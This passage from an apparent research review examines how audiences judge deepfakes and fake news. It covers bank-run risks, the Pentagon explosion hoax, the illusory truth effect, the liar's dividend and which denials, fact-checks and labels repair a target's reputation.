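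That estimate is probably far too high. Tech Monitor gives a related calculation, in which 1,000 advertisements lead 405 people to withdraw an average balance of £8,267 each, or £3.3 million in total. This assumes that two in five people shown an advertisement will empty their accounts. Most people scroll past advertisements, and many who tell a survey they are likely to move their money would never do so. If one person in a hundred withdrew their balance, the total would be about £83,000. The reported percentages also combine all respondents, so they don't show whether people who already distrusted their bank reacted more strongly. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the threat as a hazard because no run had taken place.

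Historical runs are better evidence of what depositors do. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs were considerably more likely at weak banks. Strong banks also suffered runs, especially after bad news about the economy or banks in general, but they usually survived. FStech's *New York Fed says bank runs don’t collapse strong institutions* reports that 38% of banks that suffered a run failed, with a failure rate of 63% among the weakest tenth and almost zero among the strongest.

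A fake should therefore do the most harm to a bank that really is weak, where a rumour of trouble is also most plausible. But strong banks survived these runs partly by getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. Both take time, and a bank has less time to respond when customers can move their money by phone in seconds. On the other hand, nearly all of these runs happened before the United States had federal deposit insurance, so customers then had more reason to panic.

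Some researchers now simulate bank runs with AI agents in place of customers. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), the agents see how many others withdrew in the previous round and what their contacts posted, then decide whether to withdraw. *Bank Run, Interrupted* exposes simulated customers to a viral panic post and varies the bank's reply. Such models can help show how a panic might spread, but they are weak evidence of how many real people a fake would frighten.

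A fake about a bank can also become more plausible without the bank doing anything. In December 2026 Britain's AI minister advised people to open a second bank account as protection against cyberattacks (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). A columnist in The Straits Times mentions one friend who has bought a generator and another who has stored water and tinned food (*Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash*, 2026). If such worries make a customer's prior that hackers have emptied the bank 5% instead of 1%, a fake news report with an R of 10 would raise the customer's belief to 34% instead of 9%.

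### The Pentagon explosion that nobody else saw

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts began sharing a picture of black smoke beside a large building and claiming there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was probably AI-generated. The Washington Post's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* (2023) traces one of the first posts to 10:04, from an account with 336,000 followers. A post two minutes later got at least 730,000 views. Another account, called Bloomberg Feed, had no connection to the news company but had a blue tick, which anyone could then buy for $8 a month.

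The Dow Jones share index fell about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 and had fully recovered by 10:13, according to O'Sullivan and Passantino's *'Verified' Twitter accounts share fake image of 'explosion' near Pentagon, causing confusion*. The broader S&P 500 fell by less than 0.2% according to the same article, and by about 0.3% according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The timing strongly suggests that the fake image caused the fall, though nobody can be certain why every trader sold.

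The local fire department and the Pentagon's police denied the story at 10:27, fourteen minutes after the Dow had recovered, so their denial can't explain the recovery, though the case is often told as one in which officials calmed the markets. The hoax probably failed because anyone could check it. Nate Hiner, a captain in the fire department, told The Washington Post that he needed about five minutes to check it. He had received no alert and found no emergency calls from the area, and when he looked on Twitter for eyewitnesses, he found only the same picture. The building in the picture also didn't look like the Pentagon.

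A real explosion beside the Pentagon would have produced many photographs within minutes. Suppose a real explosion had only a 1% chance of going ten minutes without anyone posting a second picture. After ten minutes without one, someone who at first thought the story 50% likely should have thought it only about 1% likely. Viewers would learn almost nothing from the lack of a second recording of the pensioner video, because nobody expects a private dinner to be recorded twice.

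The denial was still useful to people who had not looked for other evidence. It was also easy to believe, because officials could not have hidden an explosion that thousands of people would have seen or heard. But it reached far fewer people than the hoax. By 4 p.m. the Pentagon police's post had 78,000 views, about a tenth as many as the most-viewed false post. The Russian state broadcaster RT and India's Republic TV had also repeated the false story, which they later withdrew.

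Share prices also recover from a false rumour more easily than banks do, because traders who doubt the rumour can profit by buying shares while they are cheap, and their buying helps push the price back up. Depositors make no such profit by leaving their money in a bank when they doubt a rumour about it.

The hoax showed the Pentagon as the victim of an explosion, not as a wrongdoer, and nobody measured whether people thought worse of the Pentagon afterwards. The hoax is therefore evidence of how a false alarm spreads, but it tells us hardly anything about whether a trusted institution is harder to defame.

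### Armies, newsrooms and election authorities

A fake is harder to disprove when it shows an army's soldiers shooting civilians in a remote village, because few outsiders can check and the army would deny the killings whether or not they happened. Viewers then have to rely mostly on what they already think of the army. Such fakes are probably most dangerous where few people trust institutions and the authorities control information, but *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* notes that little research has examined how the public in such countries reacts to hostile deepfakes.

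Trust exposes news organisations to fakes because forgers can borrow a trusted name, as Bloomberg Feed did. The more people trust the real organisation, the more useful its name is to a forger. A newsroom also loses credibility if it repeats a fake, as Fox News did with the food-stamp videos. Recorded Future (2024) describes Operation Overload, a Russian-linked campaign that used networks of fake accounts to send false leads directly to organisations for fact-checking. The Finnish company CheckFirst identified more than 800 research and media organisations among the campaign's targets. Even if newsrooms believe none of this material, they still have to check it, which takes time.

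Election authorities depend on trust more than most institutions do, because they need the losing side to accept the result. In October 2024 a video seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. The county's election board said the same day that the envelopes and other materials were not its own, and US intelligence agencies soon attributed the video to Russia. The video appears to have been staged rather than made with AI, but AI tools can now produce similar scenes easily.

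If prior expectations matter, people who already thought that officials cheat should have believed the Bucks County video most readily. Researchers can't tell from view counts whether they did, because many people shared the video to debunk it. To find out, researchers would have to survey people about their trust in elections before such a video appeared, and separate the effect of distrust from the effect of supporting Trump.

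CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* argues that trust protects elections in Namibia, where 74% of people report high trust in the election authorities. It is plausible that people who trust the authorities are less likely to believe fakes about them, but the survey figure doesn't measure how people react to fakes. A convincing fake could also destroy the trust these people have.

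An election authority can often disprove a fake by pointing to details the forger got wrong, such as the envelopes in Bucks County. But most voters don't know what the right envelopes look like, so they have to take the authority's word for it. Voters who distrust the authority are the least likely to do that.

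## Does repetition change what audiences find plausible?

So far, we have assumed that each viewer's prior expectations are fixed. But a first fake may change what the viewer expects of the target, so the viewer judges the next one against different expectations. If so, a politician whom forgers attack repeatedly will become easier and easier to attack.

An ideal reasoner would respond to new evidence but not to repetition. Suppose a viewer thinks it 1% likely that the pensions campaigner secretly despises pensioners, and R is 10. One recording raises this to 9%. A second, from another dinner and apparently another source, raises it to 50%, and a third to 91%, assuming the viewer never suspects that one forger made all three. Watching the first clip again should change nothing, because the viewer has already taken it into account.

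People tend to judge a statement as truer simply because they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*.

In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements, then judge the truth of a second list that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% range from 0.30 to 0.44. The estimate is corrected for small studies with weak results, which seem to be missing from the literature.

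The usual explanation is that people process a familiar sentence more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. On another account, repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, so the statement seems more coherent. Some researchers add that repetition has this effect only if the statement keeps the same meaning. If they are right, a second fake of the politician insulting pensioners could be more believable because of the first, but a fake of him taking a bribe might not be.

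### Are absurd claims immune?

Psychologists long thought that repetition makes statements more believable mainly when people don't know whether they are true, and that it has hardly any effect on obvious falsehoods such as "Mars has rings around it". If so, repetition would do little to make an out-of-character fake more plausible.

In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) showed people half of a set of 80 statements, ranging from absurd to obvious, and then asked whether each of the 80 was true. Participants knew that some statements were false and that some would be repeats, according to Scientific American's *I Heard It Before, So It Must Be True*. Repetition still made them more likely to answer "true", most visibly for statements in the middle of the range.

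Fazio and colleagues argued that repetition makes every statement more plausible by the same amount, but that the effect is less visible for very plausible or very implausible statements. Similarly, if a teacher gives every pupil two extra marks in an exam, many pupils just below the pass mark now pass, while those far below it still fail.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, put this argument into a formula. If s is a statement's underlying plausibility and f is the boost from repetition, the share of people who call it true is

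Φ((s − 0.5) / 0.5) when it is new, and Φ((s + f − 0.5) / 0.5) when it is repeated.

The function Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a share, with zero becoming 50%. Aktepe and Heck estimated f at 0.068 from Fazio and colleagues' data and at 0.162 from another group's experiment. Dividing these estimates by 0.5 gives shifts of 0.136 and 0.324 along the curve.

If 5% of people believe a statement when they first see it, its position on the curve is −1.645. The larger boost moves it to −1.321, which corresponds to 9.3% of people believing it. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points, ignoring differences between individual people and statements.

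| Share who believe it when new | After the smaller boost | After the larger boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| 24% | 28% | 35% |
| 50% | 55% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% |

Aktepe and Heck compared this constant boost with three alternatives, in which the boost grows with plausibility, shrinks with it, or peaks in the middle. The constant boost explained both sets of data best. For the data of Fazio and colleagues, it outperformed a boost that peaks in the middle by a factor of 56, but this advantage nearly vanished when Aktepe and Heck changed their starting assumptions about the size of the effect, and one set of assumptions reversed it. The other group's data favoured the constant boost under every set they tried.

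Repetition increases belief in plausible and absurd claims equally only on the underlying scale, and nobody can test whether that is the right scale. Election results depend on how many people change their minds, and by that measure repetition helps an absurd claim very little.

Repetition could make a later fake more convincing, even when the accusation is unlikely and repetition alone barely changes belief. With the larger boost, belief in the least plausible claim more than doubles, from 1% to 2.3%. The formula describes shares of people rather than degrees of belief, but suppose one viewer's prior moves in the same way. A new fake with an R of 10 would then take that viewer to 19% instead of 9%. A viewer who started at 24% before the repetition would reach 84% instead of 76%.

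### Conspiracy theories

An accusation against a politician has more in common with a conspiracy theory than with trivia about planets, since conspiracy theories accuse powerful people of secret wrongdoing. In one earlier experiment, repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy theories, but the conspiracy theories were also less plausible than the trivia.

Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, repeated that experiment with false statements matched for plausibility. For example, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with a wrong definition of a hurricane, because people in a pretest had found them about equally unlikely. They published their plan before running the study. In the main experiment, 296 Americans rated how interesting they found half of the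 72 statements, then immediately rated the truth of all 72 on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Statements | New | Repeated | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2.83 | 2.91 | 0.18 |
| Trivia | 2.80 | 2.95 | 0.26 |

The difference between repetition's effects on trivia and on conspiracy theories could be due to chance (p = 0.061). However, the effect was slightly larger for trivia in an additional analysis of the individual ratings (p = 0.044), so it remains uncertain whether the two differ. A single repetition had a small effect on the conspiracy theories, making them more believable by less than a tenth of a point, but people on social media may see the same accusation dozens of times.

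Each additional repetition probably adds less than the one before. Orchinik (2024) reports this pattern in a poster on the same effect.

### Outlandish headlines

A fake might also change what people find plausible without anyone repeating its content. In *Blatantly false news increases belief in news that is merely implausible* (2024), Levari, Martel and colleagues tested whether a stream of absurd headlines makes less absurd ones easier to believe. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes their five experiments, which had nearly 5,500 participants in total.

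In the first experiment, people rated the believability of 60 invented headlines, drawn from a set of 300 with low, moderate or high implausibility. The second used real headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined, and people judged whether each was true. In the third and fourth, people simply read a long list of real headlines, as they might on social media, and then judged a short list of others. In the fifth, people judged how plausible they found true and false headlines shown in random order. In each experiment, implausible or false headlines made up 58% to 80% of what some participants saw.

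In all five experiments, those participants were more likely to believe the moderately implausible headlines, even though those headlines covered unrelated subjects. Liberals and conservatives both showed the effect. Scientific American reports the effect's direction but not its size, so the experiments are better evidence that it exists than that it matters much.

One explanation is that outlandish claims make milder ones seem more plausible by contrast. For example, after reading a claim that Bill Gates has launched "maggot milk" for the general public, a reader may find an ordinary false rumour quite reasonable.

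*Misinformation Across Generations* (Da Silva, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, used that headline and found no such shift. Two groups of 92 people read 15 headlines each, of which nine were implausible in one group and only one in the other. Both groups then rated three ambiguous false headlines almost identically, averaging 2.64 and 2.60 out of 5. The margin of error allows for a rise of almost 0.3 points, so this small study doesn't refute the larger ones, but it does suggest that brief exposure to absurd headlines has no large effect.

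Most political deepfakes are openly unreal. A video of a candidate as a film villain fools nobody, but if the shift is real, seeing many such videos could make a merely unlikely fake seem more plausible by comparison. However, the headlines in these experiments affected belief in unrelated stories, so forgers should benefit whichever target they choose. The experiments give no reason to think that the candidate shown as a villain would suffer most.

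### When people expect falsehoods

Repetition may also stop making claims more believable once people learn that most of what they see is false. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that believing repeated claims is sensible when a source is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes, because such a source is less likely to be mistaken about a claim it repeats. The argument fails for a source that mostly spreads falsehoods.

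An experiment reported by Orchinik, with 4,947 participants, compared two news feeds. In one, 12 of the 16 headlines were true, and in the other, 12 were false. Both feeds repeated the same number of true and false headlines in later rounds. Repetition increased belief much less in the mostly false feed, where most people showed no illusory truth effect and some believed headlines less after seeing them again.

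This is more consistent with the experiments on outlandish headlines than it first appears. A reader whose feed is full of nonsense may stop taking repetition as a sign of truth, yet still find a new, moderately unlikely story believable by comparison.

### From text to video

Nearly all of this evidence comes from statements that people read or heard, but pictures seem to change little. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, repetition and a credible source each made statements seem truer, and their effects added up. Adding a picture made no difference, and video likewise added little to false memories in Murphy and Flynn's experiments. We can therefore reasonably expect repeating a video to make its claim seem somewhat truer.

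But a viewer can believe a video's claim more without finding the video itself more believable. In one study, Americans who watched a deepfake of Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters thought even worse of her after a second viewing, but did not find the video more believable. The formula predicts only a small rise in believability for such an implausible clip, which the study may not have detected.

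How people watched may also have mattered. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* (2025), Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues found no illusory truth effect when people concentrated on accuracy. People scrolling through a feed usually don't concentrate on accuracy the way viewers do when they already suspect a forgery or have just rated its believability for a researcher.

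Researchers asked whether the video was believable, not whether Pelosi would do such a thing. Someone could reject the clip both times and still come to think that sympathy for the rioters was a little more typical of her, which would be a cognitive echo of the kind Thorson described.

### Does the harm compound?

Attacks on a target may make later attacks more effective, but this is still a conjecture. It is well established that repeating a claim makes it slightly more believable, and this is probably also true of claims made in videos. But it has not been established that repeating one claim about a person makes a new claim about them more believable. Bowes and Fazio note that people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others, but this could be because some people are more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

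The extra damage from a second viewing of the Pelosi video doesn't show that harm compounds. Harm compounds only if the first fake makes the second more damaging, and damage can add up without that happening. Suppose each fake lowers a politician's rating by 1 point, and 80% of the accumulated loss fades before the next one appears. The total loss then never exceeds 1.25 points, however long the attacks go on.

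Frequent attacks could even protect a target, because viewers who know that forgers keep faking him should assume a lower R. Suppose repetition has raised a viewer's prior from 1% to 2.3%, but knowing about the forgeries has lowered R from 10 to 3. The next fake would raise the viewer's estimate to 6%, compared with 9% if nobody had faked the politician before. The target is more exposed than before only if R stays above about 4.4. Repeated fakes are therefore most likely to compound when viewers never learn that the earlier clips were fake, as may happen with a local candidate whom few journalists cover.

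Repetition may be more likely to change what audiences find plausible about groups than about individuals. A video of an invented food-stamp recipient repeats a stereotype that viewers have met many times, and learning that one such clip is fake does little to help them judge the next, which shows a different invented person. But because the stereotype is already familiar, further repetition may have little additional effect.

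Researchers could use an invented politician to test whether earlier fakes make later ones more damaging. Over several weeks, one group would watch three different fakes of him insulting pensioners, and another would watch three fakes of someone else. Everyone would then say how likely he is to insult other groups, such as the unemployed, and rate him before and after watching a new fake in which he does. If the first group expects the insult more and lowers its rating of him further, the earlier fakes have made him easier to attack. Telling half of the first group that the earlier clips were forged would show whether exposing them undoes this effect.

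## When a target says a recording is fake, who is believed?

Suppose the member of parliament really did call pensioners a drain on the country, another guest filmed him, and he now says the video is AI-generated. If viewers believe him, he gains a *liar's dividend*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron's term for the benefit a guilty person gets by falsely calling a genuine recording fake. An innocent politician would say the same about a forged video, so viewers who can't tell whether a video is real have to judge the denial by what they already expected of the politician.

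*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines the liar's dividend as the chance that a recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. This definition makes the dividend the same for every politician, but it should depend heavily on the viewer's prior expectations. A viewer who finds a remark nearly unthinkable for a politician will probably reject a genuine video of it even before the politician denies it, while a viewer who finds the remark typical will hardly doubt the video.

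A denial should change an audience's belief only a little, because guilty people deny things too. If every innocent politician would deny a remark, and so would half of the guilty ones, a denial halves the odds that the politician made it.

| Viewer's prior | Belief after the video | Belief after the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (knows his work on pensions) | 9% | 5% |
| 24% (has never heard of him) | 76% | 61% |
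| 90% (thinks him a snob) | 99% | 98% |

These figures are the same whether the target is lying or telling the truth, so audiences are more likely to believe a guilty target with a good record than an innocent one with a bad record.

### False denials of text and video

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested false denials in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022, and published their plans for the experiments beforehand. They used real embarrassing or insensitive remarks by four former politicians, two from each party. Participants either watched a video of the remark or read a text based on a transcript of the same clip. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, and others read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false.

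The statement came in two versions. One appealed to *informational uncertainty* with the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (quoted in Williamson, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*). The other, *oppositional rallying*, blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to supporters to stand by him.

When the politician denied a text report, support rose by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments after the first version of the denial and 0.21 after the second. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial.

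Only one of four tests of denials against video found a clear gain, which was 0.14 standard deviations for oppositional rallying in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues had expected denials to work less well against video because people think video is harder to fake. The model predicts the same. Suppose a reader gives a written report an R of 3, a viewer gives a video an R of 100, and both start at 24%. The report raises the reader to 49%, and the video raises the viewer to 97%. A denial then lowers the reader to 32% but the viewer only to 94%.

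Other explanations are possible. The politicians called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody made the effort to fabricate it, whereas they only had to call the text untrue. Many participants also found some of the videos familiar, and people who remember a clip from the news have good reason to ignore a claim that it is fake.

The one success against video may reflect growing awareness of deepfakes. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false claims could become more effective as awareness grows. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different pool of participants, and either might explain the result. All five experiments predate the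 video generators of 2026, so their reassuring result for video is probably out of date.

It is less clear that the politicians gained support because people believed them. In three of the experiments, the denials had no clear effect on belief in the scandal. In the fifth, researchers asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and denials lowered the share who thought so from 44% to about 35%. Some people may simply have liked a politician who fought back.

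Mentioning misinformation may add little to a denial. In the third experiment, 2,996 people read an informational uncertainty claim, a plain denial or an apology. The informational uncertainty claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. Support after the plain denial fell in between and was not clearly distinguishable from the other two. Politicians denied things long before deepfakes existed, and this result leaves open whether deepfakes have made denial more effective.

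### Why an apology is a different comparison

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), did find a liar’s dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement that either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Both ratings below run from 1 to 7, and 4 on the second means "undecided".

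| | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Texas Republican | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Connecticut Democrat | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seems manipulated, Texas Republican | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seems manipulated, Connecticut Democrat | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gain in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, far larger than anything Schiff and colleagues found. But in their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared denial with no response, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which is a confession. In the pensioner example, the stranger is 76% sure after the video. A denial lowers that to 61%, and an apology raises it to nearly 100%. The same denial looks more than twice as effective compared with an apology as it does compared with no response. Because Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw no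 response, we can't tell how much the deepfake claim helped the politicians and how much the apology hurt them.

The apology probably accounts for much of the gain in leadership ratings, since only about a sixth of that gain was associated with a stronger belief that the video was manipulated. Apologizing for an offensive remark can show decency, but someone who admits to being drunk at work has more or less conceded incompetence.

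Even after the politician apologized and accepted that the Texas video was real, participants were on average undecided about whether it was manipulated. Perhaps slurred speech looks like slowed-down footage. People may also have become more willing to doubt video in general by 2024.

In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch people a genuine video of the EU politician Frans Timmermans speaking about climate policy. Some then read a bogus fact-check that called the video either inaccurate or a deepfake, while one group saw no accusation. Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it reduced the video's credibility just as much.

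So a false label can discredit a real video even without an apology for comparison. But the label came from a supposed fact-checker, whom people have more reason to trust than a politician trying to save his career. The speech also contained no scandal, so the experiment doesn't show that a guilty speaker could escape blame this way.

### What happened in Sudan

When Mubarak Ardol falsely blamed AI for the leaked recording about the 2018 revolution, his reputation seems to have counted against him. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* reports that 91.4% of the 105 most-liked comments analysed expressed distrust of his statement, and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason commenters gave was that AI could not have produced the recording's overlapping voices, local jargon and private jokes. About a sixth of the reasons concerned his character. One commenter wrote that his true nature had "been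 known for a long time".

The opposite happened to Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war that began in April 2023, supporters of the Sudanese army spread a rumour that he was dead and dismissed genuine footage of him as AI-generated. In a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 378 people had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour. Only 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest rejected it or weren't sure. Hemedti's own word that he was alive is unlikely to have convinced more people than the video did.

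The study attributes much of this to motivated reasoning, since many Sudanese wanted Hemedti dead. A third of those surveyed said the news of his death had made them happy. But prominent politicians had also said he was dead, and anyone who believed them had reason to doubt new footage of him, whatever they wanted to be true. As with the real videos that American partisans took for fakes, expectation and desire could both lead people to reject the footage.

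According to the study, comments are an unreliable guide to what people believe. Nobody had asked the commenters whether they thought the recording was genuine, and people who comment on political posts are probably more partisan than those who only read them. Choosing the most-liked comments also favours views the crowd already shares. Some of those who mocked Ardol may have been enjoying his embarrassment without thinking much about the recording.

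### Innocent people who deny

There seems to be no experiment in which viewers watch a deepfake and then hear its innocent target deny it, with a comparison group that hears no denial. This is a large gap, because most victims of a believable fake are in that situation. Schiff and colleagues suspect that if viewers dismiss false claims that a video is a deepfake, they may also dismiss true ones, so there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

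The closest test used written news items rather than a recording. *Displacing misinformation about events* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2021) reports an October 2012 experiment in which 1,000 Americans read short news items about Don Swensen, an invented Alaska state senator who suddenly resigns. One group learned only that he had resigned. A second also read hints that he was under investigation for bribery. A third read the hints and then his denial, backed by a letter from prosecutors saying that he was not under investigation. A fourth read all of this and also learned that he was leaving to become president of a university.

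The hints lowered Swensen's rating by 0.58 points on a six-point scale. Among people who also read the denial and the letter, it was still 0.39 points lower than in the first group, so strong evidence had reversed only about a third of the drop. When the responses were weighted to match the population, it reversed only about a fifth. Once people knew about the new job, the researchers could no longer detect a drop. The job may have improved his rating partly because university presidents are respected, but it also made people less likely to think that he had taken bribes.

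Nyhan and Reifler conclude that a denial leaves the event unexplained, so people keep the explanation they already have. A man who says only "that isn't me" leaves viewers wondering why a recording of him exists. He would probably do better to say who made it and why, as the police eventually did in the Pikesville case, but private people can rarely find that out on their own. Liars can also invent a culprit. Oppositional rallying does roughly this, and it was the only kind of denial that Schiff and colleagues found to work against video.

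Denying a fake also publicises it. *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) describes candidates who must choose between drawing attention to an AI attack ad and letting voters believe it. Suppose a denial repairs a third of the damage among everyone who hears it, and the fake still does two thirds of its damage among people who first learn of it from the denial. If 10,000 people have seen the fake and all of them hear the denial, it reduces the total damage only if fewer than 5,000 other people learn of the fake from it.

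If the target ignores the fake, viewers who expect any innocent person to protest may take the silence as an admission. The calculation above leaves out this risk.

### Party, gender and reputation

Sharing a politician's party has made only a modest difference to how well false denials work. When the evidence was text, oppositional rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. The difference was no longer clear when Schiff and colleagues looked only at attentive participants. Appeals to uncertainty also worked somewhat better within the politician's own party, and neither strategy reduced support among people from the other party.

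In the Timmermans experiment, the false label did the most harm among people who thought climate change was urgent, and who were therefore most likely to agree with him. If party loyalty or wishful thinking determined whom people believe, the label should have swayed these people least. They may have trusted the video more to begin with, and so had more trust to lose. Nyhan and Reifler did not assign Swensen a political party, so their experiment can't show whether truthful denials work differently.

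No experiment appears to have tested whether viewers believe a man's denial more readily than a woman's. For sexual images, the model predicts that they would believe the woman more readily, because forgers make so many more fakes of women that an image is hardly evidence against her. But being believed may not help her much if people blame her anyway, as some of the women interviewed in Bangladesh described.

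Reputation should matter most, but researchers have tested it less than any other factor. Schiff and colleagues chose four scandals that people in a pilot study found similarly embarrassing and similarly easy to fake, which made the comparison fair but left little variation to study. Grohmann and colleagues chose two politicians their participants didn't know, and found no clear difference in how much the deepfake claim helped each of them. Nobody seems to have tested the same denial from a politician with a good record and one with a bad record. The prediction that an honest target with a bad reputation will fare worse than a lying target with a good one therefore rests on the model and a few comments about Mubarak Ardol.

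## Which countermeasures work when a fake is plausible?

A correction might convince viewers that the member of parliament never insulted pensioners and still leave them liking him less. A good countermeasure therefore has to repair the target's reputation as well as correct false beliefs. It also has to work on viewers who find the insult typical of him, because they see no reason to doubt it and won't look for a correction. Viewers who find it out of character are already suspicious and need little help.

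Even a perfect correction can only return viewers to the opinion they held before they saw the fake, so someone who already thought the person in it was a snob would still expect him to say the kind of thing it showed.

### Fact-checks

Dan reports the most encouraging result, that a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage from fake scandal videos and in some cases removed it. In the experiment, which had 2,085 participants, videos falsely suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal worsened people's attitudes and feelings towards an innocent politician and changed how they intended to vote. Cheapfakes and deepfakes both did substantial damage, but text-only fakes did not.

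Fact-checks were much less effective in the three-wave study of the Pelosi and Buma videos. They lowered belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

Plausibility may explain the difference. A fact-check works by lowering belief, so it can repair only the damage that belief caused. Most viewers already doubted the Pelosi and Buma videos, and much of the damage may have come from how unpleasant they were to watch. Voters know that politicians get into sex, corruption and prejudice scandals, so Dan's participants may have believed more of what they saw.

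Suppose a believable fake lowers a politician's rating by 2 points out of 10, with 1.8 of those points lost because people believe it, and an absurd fake lowers it by 1 point, with 0.2 lost because people believe it. A fact-check that removes every false belief would undo 90% of the damage from the believable fake but only 20% of the damage from the absurd one. If the real figures are anything like this, fact-checks work best against plausible fakes, even though these are the hardest for people to doubt on their own. Nobody seems to have tested this by using the same fact-check on a plausible and an implausible fake of the same person.

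Fame could also matter. If viewers hardly know a politician, the scandal may be almost their only reason to dislike that person, and learning that it was false would remove that reason. This could help explain Dan's result if participants knew less about the politician than Americans know about Pelosi. But obscurity doesn't guarantee a full recovery. Don Swensen, the invented state senator, regained only about a third of his lost rating after a denial and a letter from prosecutors.

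The wording of the fact-checks may have mattered too. Petrova describes the ones about Pelosi and Buma as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Refuting what a politician says in a video doesn't show that the politician never said it. Participants did become less likely to think the footage was real, but they also had to read the offensive claims again.

Spearing and colleagues suggest another reason why some corrections fail. Earlier research often found that corrections fully repaired people's impressions of someone, but it mostly used false descriptions of how the person behaved in general. An accusation about a specific event is harder to withdraw because a correction can leave the event unexplained, as with Swensen's resignation. In the hit-and-run experiment, the correction did not identify who drove the car.

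On this account, fakes are hardest to correct when they attribute a real event to the wrong person. If money really has disappeared from a charity, proving that the treasurer's confession is a deepfake still leaves people wondering who took it. The pensioner video should be easier to correct, because without the video there is no scandal. But this doesn't explain the Pelosi and Buma cases, since their speeches were also entirely invented.

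### Labels on the fake itself

A label reaches people together with the fake, while they may never see a fact-check published a day later. Clark and Lewandowsky tested labels on the video of John Carter, the invented official who seems to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first read that the video was a deepfake, and others read only that deepfakes exist. The researchers also showed both messages before an unaltered recording of the confession. All ratings run from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes).

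| Message before the video | Carter is guilty (deepfake) | Carter is guilty (real video) | It is a deepfake (deepfake) | It is a deepfake (real video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

Without a message, participants had little idea whether the video was fake, and the specific label made a large difference. So labels can work on people who had no particular reason for doubt, though not completely. Of those who saw the deepfake with the specific label, 47% still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it, compared with 87% of those who saw no message and 10% of those who couldn't hear the confession.

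The label also made viewers doubt the real confession. If a platform mislabeled a genuine clip as fake, a guilty man would therefore benefit from the liar's dividend, with real evidence against him dismissed as fake, even if he never denied the confession.

Few participants relied on the label alone. Of the 28 people who saw the labelled deepfake and thought it fake, 20 mentioned something in the video, such as visual flaws, and only 12 mentioned the warning. Yet *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that warnings do not enable people to look closer and find the irregularities themselves. People therefore have to trust whoever issued the label, and they may dismiss it as politically biased. They are probably most tempted to do so when the fake confirms their expectations.

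Spearing and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 1,250 new participants, in which a voiceover introduced the deepfake witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning lowered the accused politician's guilt rating more when the witness seemed respectable, probably because people had believed her more to begin with. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the effect that the deepfake had with the respectable witness and no warning.

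Discrediting the apparent witness is also a poor policy. If a forger cloned a real doctor's voice to accuse a politician, attacking the doctor's character would hurt a second innocent person.

#### Who remembers the label

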